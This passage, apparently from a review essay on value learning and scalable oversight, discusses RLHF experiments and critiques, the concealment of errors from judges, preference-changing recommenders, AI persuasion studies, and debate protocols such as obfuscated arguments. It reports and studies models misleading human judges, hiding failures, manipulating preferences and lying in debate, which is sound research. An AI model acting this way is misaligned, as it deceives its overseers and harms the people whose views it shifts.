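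Accuracy barely rose in any of the three. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but could pass every test a judge wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

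Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on much of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward arguments only for how they sounded. The language model being trained saw only the opening, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They reran the experiment with a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and had the language model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues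 replied that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The criticism makes the experiment poor evidence about well-run RLHF. It may still show, more narrowly, that a model learns to sound right when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. People judging a superhuman system could be in the same position as the reward model, though they would lack ability rather than text. But even this lesson is shaky, because when Chandna and colleagues hid most of the story again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The experiment is also weak evidence about a system that knows the right answer when its judge doesn't, because the model in the experiment usually couldn't know it either.

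### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who rate an outcome are rating what they believe happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds this to the standard model of RLHF. The judge in the paper is still noisily rational, but compares the rewards they *expect* given what they saw. Lang and colleagues say that noisy rationality is false in practice and call it an optimistic assumption, since they expect real judges to cause at least as much trouble. Using this false assumption is sound because they are looking for failures rather than a guarantee.

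In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can skip the installation, try it, or try it with error messages switched off. Suppose, using invented values, that an attempt works half the time, and that success is worth 5, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4, and no attempt 0. When the log is silent, the judge assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to no attempt.

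| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −4p |
| Tries, with errors visible | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | 0.5 | 2.5 − 2p |

Hiding errors looks best whenever p is below 0.5, so a trusting judge trains the assistant to conceal its failures. More comparisons only reinforce this behavior.

A suspicious judge causes a different problem. Some software installs silently when all goes well. If the judge suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print long logs that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step. They call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*.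 Suppose that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that the best policy doesn't look best to the judge but a worse one does. They prove that the worse policy must then show at least one of these problems.

An algorithm can do better if it is told what the judge sees and believes. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while an algorithm given this information found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. More data wouldn't have fixed the fourth case, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the error messages were on. The judge's choices therefore reveal only an average of the two possibilities, and the algorithm can't learn how much the judge minds the concealment.

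Somebody would have to write down what each real judge believes about everything the log doesn't show. A more capable system does more work that nobody watches, so there is more to write down. A judge who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves would need no log, but nobody understands these systems that well.

### Values in the person's own picture of the world

Showing the judge everything still might not be enough. In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described what he called the *pointers problem*. People care about things like health and friendship, which they infer using their own model of the world rather than observe directly. To serve those values, a system has to find what corresponds to "health" in its own model, and a more capable system's model may be so different that nothing in it does.

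Charlie Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) and the discussion below it give the example of someone who says they want to stay healthy. A system could record this as a wish for health or as a wish for organs in a certain state. With today's medicine, the two descriptions lead to much the same advice, and the person's choices fit both equally well. Once machines can replace organs, someone who wants to be healthy might gladly become a cyborg, but someone who wants to keep their organs would refuse.

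Steiner thinks that training a system to predict people makes this worse, because the system predicts more accurately when it models them in finer detail than they use when they talk about what they want. A commenter objected that different brains also encode the world differently, yet travellers learn what foreigners value. Steiner replied that travellers succeed by talking to people and learning their concepts, while many value learning schemes give a system only snippets of behaviour.

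That reply is less convincing now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human conversation and use words like "healthy" sensibly in ordinary cases. But we can't tell from these cases whether a model has the person's concept or a close substitute, because both give the same answers.

### Outcomes nobody has thought about

The person who wants to stay healthy may also have no view about becoming a cyborg. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences, discusses this in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, but considers only underdefined values hard to deal with. His example is an elected leader who starts to act like an autocrat. People are ready to resist a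 tyranny, or to wait and vote out a bad government, but this case has features of both, so many people have no settled preference about what to do.

RLHF will still assign rewards to unfamiliar outcomes. If people split evenly between two of them, the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same reward, just as it would if everyone had considered them carefully and found them equally good. If the wording of the question tips most people toward one, the model gives that outcome a higher reward, even though the wording created the preference. This problem is rare with familiar products but will be common with a system that can bring about things nobody has seen before.

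### When the system changes the preference

In the cases so far, the person's preferences have stayed fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system assumes preferences are fixed but can change them.

In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a believer and rates them at +100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, and doing nothing is worth 0. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

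−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

so the system converts him. It does so whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders which use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have essentially this objective.

Using only Bob's original ratings protects him if he starts out sceptical of conspiracies. But if he already believes in them when the system learns his ratings, it will act to keep him believing. A therapy chatbot fitted to a patient's initial views could likewise encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have questioned.

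Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that allow for changing preferences. Each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing. They doubt that a better formula would solve this, because the mathematics doesn't show which influence is bad. Suppose the system instead persuades Bob to take up running, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be identical, but most people would call this help. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which influence is bad.

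The news reader clicks on A but prefers B on reflection. After a year of A every night, they might prefer A on reflection too. If we then tested the system by asking them whether they endorse what it learned, it would pass, even though the year of A had changed their preference.

AI systems are already good at changing people's minds when instructed to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. Compared with an unrelated chat, a text conversation with an elite debater raised participants' agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, where participants could donate from a £1 bonus, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

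The advantage came largely from volume. An AI system limited to human message length and typing speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

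The AI systems' influence on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and their effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months. The experiments also tested only single conversations, typically about 15 minutes long, and opinions on policy are less deeply held than values. They show what systems can do when instructed, but not whether training on approval would produce the same behaviour without instruction. The result about accuracy is the most worrying for value learning, because a system can easily win approval from a judge who responds to the number of claims and not to their truth.

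### Why trial and error may not reveal the mistake

For work beyond human ability, nobody can supply a true score like the one in the van game. Developers usually inspect some outputs themselves, but as Wen and colleagues point out, an answer that misleads the judges can also mislead the developers. If the system is powerful enough, its first visible failure may be irreversible.

Geoffrey Irving expects a shift when systems pass human level. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed, objected that people have trained superhuman Go programs without disaster. Irving answered that the outcome depends on the opponent. A program trained against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then it plays badly and loses heavily to a strong one. Irving, who used to be roughly a 1-dan amateur, says he also gets worse when he plays too many weak opponents.

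Human judges are like the fixed opponent because their ability stays roughly the same while the system improves. The best Go programs avoid the trap by playing against increasingly strong versions of themselves, and the rules of Go determine who won. Nobody has a rule for determining whether an outcome is good for people. A Go player can also discover bad habits by losing to someone better, but a system that has become more capable than its judges has no better judge to reveal its bad habits.

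Others expect good behaviour to carry over because more capable models generalise better. Irving partly agrees but thinks AI companies rely on this too much. The companies plan to use each model to help supervise the next. He imagines that a model starting close enough to good behaviour might keep correcting itself towards it, while one starting slightly further off might exploit its reward more and more. A perfect model could supervise the training of all its predecessors, but developers have to train the predecessors first.

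Steiner makes the more precise objection that "generalise well" can mean at least three things: predicting more answers of the kind the model has already seen, extending the pattern to new situations, or giving better answers than the flawed people who supplied the data. Progress on the first doesn't guarantee progress on the others, and ambitious value learning needs the last. According to Steiner, the data don't determine how to go beyond the data, so that information has to come from the model's design and training, much as normative assumptions do.

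Irving's claim that all existing evidence comes from systems below human level is too strong. Systems surpass people in one skill at a time, and they seem to have done so in text persuasion. Researchers can therefore study some superhuman behaviour now. But they could measure persuasion because donations are easy to count, and cases are harder when human judgement is the only measure available.

### Defining the missing preferences

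If people have no preference about a new outcome, value learning needs some way to define the right answer. One option is idealised reflection, the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell use. This assumes that reflection leads to a single answer and that it corrects people without steering them. The second assumption is doubtful when people have to learn about the outcome from the system itself, which can choose what to tell them and in what order.

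Armstrong's research agenda tries to build the answer out of the preferences that people already have:

1. Find the person's *partial preferences*. Each comes from a small mental model in which the person labels one outcome as better than another, such as seeing a film with a friend instead of alone. It leaves out nearly everything else in the world.
2. Translate these into the system's own terms, extend them to more situations and put them on a common scale.
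3. Use the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, to decide how to combine the rest.
4. Where the meta-preferences give no guidance, apply default rules. Preferences about the world simply add up. Preferences about the kind of person one wants to be combine more gently, so that none of them loses too much.
5. Produce a utility function, which gives every possible history of the world a number.

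The choice of default rule can change the result. Suppose one plan satisfies two preferences to degrees 10 and 0, and another satisfies both to degree 4. Adding the degrees favours the first plan, 10 to 8, while a rule that protects the less satisfied preference favours the second. Adding seems reasonable if the preferences are for economic growth and more parks, but if they are for honesty and kindness, few people would want to give up either one entirely.

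In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong defends the untidiness of this procedure. People with very simple preferences, or none, can easily reach reflective equilibrium, so he fears that pushing people towards it would discard much of what they care about. He wants a utility function mainly because it is stable, while other kinds of preference can drift in directions nobody chose.

He gets around his own impossibility theorem by assuming that a person's preferences are whatever their mental models label as better at that moment, even if they say or do something else. This assumption is too strong for the news reader, whose mental model at midnight may well label A as better. The impulse then counts as a genuine preference unless a meta-preference overrules it. The procedure also returns an answer even when the person has no relevant preference, and that answer depends heavily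 on default rules the designers wrote.

Steiner prefers the outline to most proposals but thinks it leaves the hardest part unexplained. To extract a partial preference, the system must already understand the mental model behind it, which is the pointers problem again. He compares the agenda to drawing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out.

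He also raises the more basic problem that there may be no single true set of values to find. In his view, what people want can be described in more than one way, and two people who agree about every everyday case may still disagree about a utopia. Regret compares the learned reward function with a true one, so if there is no true set of values, regret has no exact meaning in such cases. Researchers would then need another standard, such as whether people approve of how the system interprets them.

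This is too strong as a claim about all values. Any sensible description of the contestant who misspells a word and goes red will include a wish to spell it correctly. The claim is more plausible for the cyborg and the utopia, but in those cases a standard based on approval assumes that people can judge interpretations of themselves, even those supplied by a persuasive system. One commenter suggested that the system could work out every reasonable way to extend a person's values, construct cases where the extensions disagree, and ask the person about those cases. Steiner doubted that people would give consistent or well-considered answers about such remote cases.

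Armstrong advises avoiding futures in which people's moral categories break down, because he thinks a large loss is more likely there than a large gain. He doesn't object to radical change as such. To follow this advice, people have to notice when a proposal would lead to such a future, but a system optimizing for approval has an incentive to describe an unfamiliar outcome in familiar words.

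## Debate: one assumption revised step by step

In *debate*, two AI systems argue about a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. The idea is that if one system misleads the judge, an equally capable opponent could point this out. Debate is a form of *scalable oversight*, the use of AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

Debate theory starts from an assumption about preferences that is too strong. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), work on scalable oversight assumes that some function encodes people's true preferences and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. If so, every question about what people want has one right answer, and the only difficulty is working it out. Theorists have kept this assumption since 2018 while revising another one, about how much the debaters can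 compute.

### A reliable judge and unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the game with a person who asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the person leans towards it until the first system points out that their passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person only has to recognise that each point matters, not think of it themselves. After training, developers can use a system's answer without holding the debate.

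The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether this is true of human judges is an empirical question, but Irving and colleagues first wanted to know how much debate could achieve at best. They replaced the human judge with a reliable computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. They also gave the debaters unlimited computing power.

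Suppose one system, the proposer, defends the answer "yes" with one of two arguments, and the other, the critic, has two possible replies to each. The table shows what the judge would conclude.

| Proposer's argument | Critic makes reply 1 | Critic makes reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | Yes | No |
| Second argument | Yes | Yes |

The proposer can always win by choosing the second argument. If the second row also contained a "no", the critic could always win. The judge reads one argument and one reply, but the outcome depends on the whole table because both sides pick their best moves. With 20 alternating statements and two options for each, there are 1,048,576 possible debates, but the judge reads only 20 statements.

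A polynomial-time judge alone can answer only questions that are easy to compute. With one system that supplies a worked solution, the judge can also handle *NP*, the class of problems where a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play between two debaters lets the judge answer every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses an older result that every such problem can be rewritten as a game in which two players alternate moves and anyone can quickly check who won, and the debaters play that game.

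For example, suppose the proposer claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The critic asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The correct counts are 41,538 and 36,960, but the proposer's two figures have to add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and the critic picks that half. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is about a single number. If it is 91, the proposer has to insist that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether one number is prime.

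Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the judge's limits need not restrict what training can achieve.

They also tried the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random non-blank pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter.

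| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can change its answer | Honest side wins, liar commits to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest side did well in the last column, given that the liar won if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance helped the honest side a great deal, because the liar could no longer adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let the honest debater show only non-blank pixels, so it couldn't point to the gap that proves a digit isn't an 8.

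The experiment shows that the game can help a weak judge, but its setup made the honest debater's task easier. The debaters could reveal only true pixels, whereas a real debate can include false statements. A search program with full access to the judge also tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so neither debater was likely to miss a good reply.

### People in every role

Language models could not hold a serious debate in 2019, so *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge. Irving and Askell expected judges above some threshold of ability to see through misleading arguments, and judges below it to end up more biased than before. They called the threshold an intuition and didn't know whether people are above it.

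A fair test of debate is hard to design. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must not, and a false answer has to be plausible. The judge needs a few facts to check, and the full argument should be too long to write out. The debaters also need practice at lying, or the honest ones may win only because their opponents haven't learned to deceive well.

Irving and Askell's informal trials ran into further problems. In one game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest side usually won, but a judge could spoil the test by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because human liars struggle to invent details that quickly but an AI system might not. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the judge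 sided with the liar. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

They also hoped to find "superjudges", like the amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. Nobody knew whether someone who judges debates well in one field would also judge them well in another.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems in which people acted as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, so the researchers kept changing the rules. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning helped. Under *cross-examination*, the system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't adjust its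 answer to fit.

They could not fix one trick, the *obfuscated argument*, in which a liar builds a long argument for a false conclusion with a few flawed steps that neither side can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller ones that nobody has been able to find. The liar argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Saying so doesn't help, because the liar can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

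A judge could learn to distrust that particular argument, but the physics arguments were harder to recognise. To make one, the liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar has plenty of plausible false claims to rely on.

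Suppose an argument splits into ten parts, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten again, giving 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A critic who has to guess will lead the judge to the mistake about once in 1,000 debates. The judge will nearly always see a correct step and believe the dishonest debater.

The false assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power failed here. In the prime-counting game, the critic had to know which half of the range contained the error. An unlimited critic could count the primes to find out, but a real debater can know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust only the conclusions the debaters could verify with their own resources, a much smaller set than PSPACE.

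Barnes and Christiano's evidence came from a small group of researchers and contractors, and they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. But the problem arose in ordinary language between people who were just trying to win, so it is hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity. Honest arguments also looked much like the flawed ones. Some already contained about 30 claims when less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the last step to decide for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

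### Limiting what the honest debater must compute

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the honest debater a realistic amount of computing power instead of an unlimited amount. The dishonest debater's computing power is still unlimited.

In the simplest version of the protocol, the proposer writes out every step of its argument, the critic names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T × log T, and the number of human verdicts does not depend on T. Obfuscation fails because the critic can go through the whole argument until it finds the mistake.

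Having two competing debaters matters because nobody can write human judgement as code. Computer scientists already had methods by which a weak computer can check the work of a single powerful one, but these methods need exact mathematical rules for what counts as correct. Their main theorems are false when part of the calculation is a black box, as human judgement is here. Competition between the debaters makes efficient checking possible even with the black box.

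The full protocol also allows for judges who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine improves learning in college students, excluding studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters examine that study. The proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

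This version assumes that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to individual verdicts, and a number K measures that sensitivity. If each verdict's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. According to the theorem, the number of verdicts grows with K², not with the length of the argument.

A fixed number can still be very large. When K is 1, the published protocol has to detect errors of less than 0.2 percentage points in the proposer's prediction, and its formula calls for

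192 × 150² × ln(100) ≈ 20 million

human verdicts on the disputed step. Proofs often use much larger constants than necessary, and a practical version could accept more risk, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the method is affordable.

The new false assumption is that the proposer can write out a complete argument that a person could check step by step. This gives up much of debate's appeal, because the debaters can no longer skip most of a huge argument. A programming system, for instance, would have to document every part of its code in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Some knowledge can't be written out this way at all. Barnes and Christiano had already observed that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of many things they couldn't explain to a layperson in steps the layperson could check, because they rely on concepts and instincts built up through experience.

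### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to arguments too long to write out in full. They changed what the critic has to do. Instead of finding the flaw, it estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so they call it the *estimator*. The *prover* then has to show that an estimate is wrong:

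1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. It can also decline to bet.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a step that a person can judge.

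The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it bets in the right direction, and loses points if it bets in the wrong one. The stakes rise each round, so what a dishonest estimator gains by lying early can't make up for what it loses when it is caught later.

Suppose the prover's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the conclusion has a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, its average gain is

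0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. The estimator has held off the false argument without finding the flaw.

The theorem has two parts. *Soundness* means that for any prover strategy, there is an estimator that needs not much more computing power than the prover and keeps the prover from gaining much from wrong answers. *Completeness* means that an honest prover earns at least a certain minimum against any estimator, however powerful. Developers could then tell from the prover's average score whether training had succeeded.

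Completeness requires assuming that the honest prover can answer every subclaim it relies on and that its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

Suppose that 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion rests on that majority. Overturning two of the eight would leave a tie. Picking those two at random gives each of the eight a 25% chance of being overturned, and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. If the conclusion needs all 12 claims to be true, overturning any one is enough. Picking that one at random gives each claim a 1 in 12 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 12. Arguments that combine many separate pieces of evidence are therefore more stable than long chains of reasoning.

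An honest prover can lose with a long chain. Take the argument with 1,000 steps again, but now suppose that every step is correct. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one is wrong, which gives each step a 99.9% probability of being right. The honest prover reaches a step, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains 0.001. With three rounds of splitting and a ρ of 4, the protocol expects an honest prover to earn at least

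1 / 4⁴ ≈ 0.004.

The correct argument does not meet the protocol's requirements, so the protocol rejects it as it would an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety. Without stability, debate may reject true conclusions, but the estimator can still stop the prover from winning with false ones.

The reward for even a stable argument is very small in this example, so developers would need precise measurements to detect success. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each round. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can split an argument into only a few parts at a time.

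An earlier preprint defined the stability assumption using *conditional* probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the truth of others), and its main theorem was wrong. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since replaced the protocol with a simpler one for exactly the same class of stable problems. It also restores a stronger guarantee from the original theory, that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

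These theorems don't establish how many important arguments are stable. They also concern the best strategies, which training may not find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be at the centre of any theory of scalable oversight. In 2018, Irving and colleagues described one way training could go wrong. Two systems learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither is telling any. The first to start lying again then beats the other.

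### From theorems to experiments

Researchers usually test debate by giving the debaters a text that the judge can't read, so that extra knowledge stands in for superior ability. *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit to judges from short debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer exchanges between people and did find a benefit. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

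In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. One would fear the opposite from training a single system to persuade, so this result supports the idea that competition makes a difference.

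The advantage may depend on the hidden text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks with model judges. Debate always beat listening to a single adviser assigned a side at random. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information. A superhuman system may have no hidden text, only a better understanding of facts available to everyone.

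In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They treated oversight as a game between the two and measured ability with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead usually makes a player about ten times as likely to win as to lose. They then estimated the success rate of *nested* oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

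Debate did best of the four, but a method that fails about half the time is a poor basis for trusting a dangerous system. The numbers come from particular games and models, and better protocols might improve them. I would rely less on the exact percentages than on the pattern, which is that oversight gets harder as the gap grows and adding intermediate supervisors doesn't guarantee success.

Researchers have since begun to use debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate benefits weak judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their reward less when the feedback comes from another AI model. The second paper leaves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic measure of success, to future work, although it describes these as the tasks where oversight is most valuable.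 It also lists making judges harder to exploit as remaining work.

Most of these experiments assume that a model can stand in for the human judge, which may also be misleading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and model judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. Debate improved people's judgement in five experiments with 507 participants. In more than 40 experiments with weaker language models as judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to losses of accuracy, and most settings showed no comparable gain. Experiments with weak models as judges may therefore underestimate how much debate can help people, much as simulated teachers misled researchers about how people teach robots.

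People who were less confident at the start benefited more. This is encouraging for questions people know they are unsure about, but less so for mistaken beliefs they hold firmly.

### What remains untested about the judges

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument needs four claims:

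1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system stays about as honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim, and they say little about whether people can play the part of the judge. Several assumptions about people remain largely untested for debaters far more capable than their judges:

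- **People can judge a small step out of context.** A judge may have to rule on one inference in a proof thousands of pages long, without knowing what most of the words mean.
- **The best strategy against a human judge is honest.** Showing that honesty beats today's debaters doesn't rule out a better liar.
- **Good judgement carries over.** Experimenters can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, but the judges will have to rule on questions without them.
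- **Debaters can predict what people will say.** The 2023 protocol assumes that they know human verdicts very accurately, and its inventors wonder whether this attributes too much power to them.
- **People's errors are not systematic.** The 2023 paper allows verdicts to vary at random, but leaves open what happens if the judge consistently gives wrong answers to some questions.

Systematic errors are especially difficult because the theorems define the correct answer in terms of the judge's verdicts. Suppose two systems debate whether to show a reader a sensational news item or an informative one. They can establish what each item contains and how the reader felt after reading similar ones, which may leave only the question of whether the reader would, on reflection, rather be entertained or informed. If the judge reliably gets this wrong, a good estimator will predict that wrong verdict,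 and the debate can satisfy every condition of the theorem while recommending the wrong item.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. A debater could begin with a falsehood that the judge believes, and its opponent might never change the judge's mind. The title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) states the worry as a finding. The prompts for its scripted debates fix the evidence, stance and conclusion of each turn, and separately control how the argument connects them. This design is useful because it can separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of evidence.

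The 2018 paper suggests taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight, training judges, or finding out which questions people judge badly and not relying on debate for those. Voting doesn't help if the judges share a bias. The last suggestion is the most promising for systematic errors, but to identify those questions, researchers need a way to recognise wrong verdicts without depending on the same judges. They have one for physics problems and hidden stories, but not for what people would want after enough reflection.
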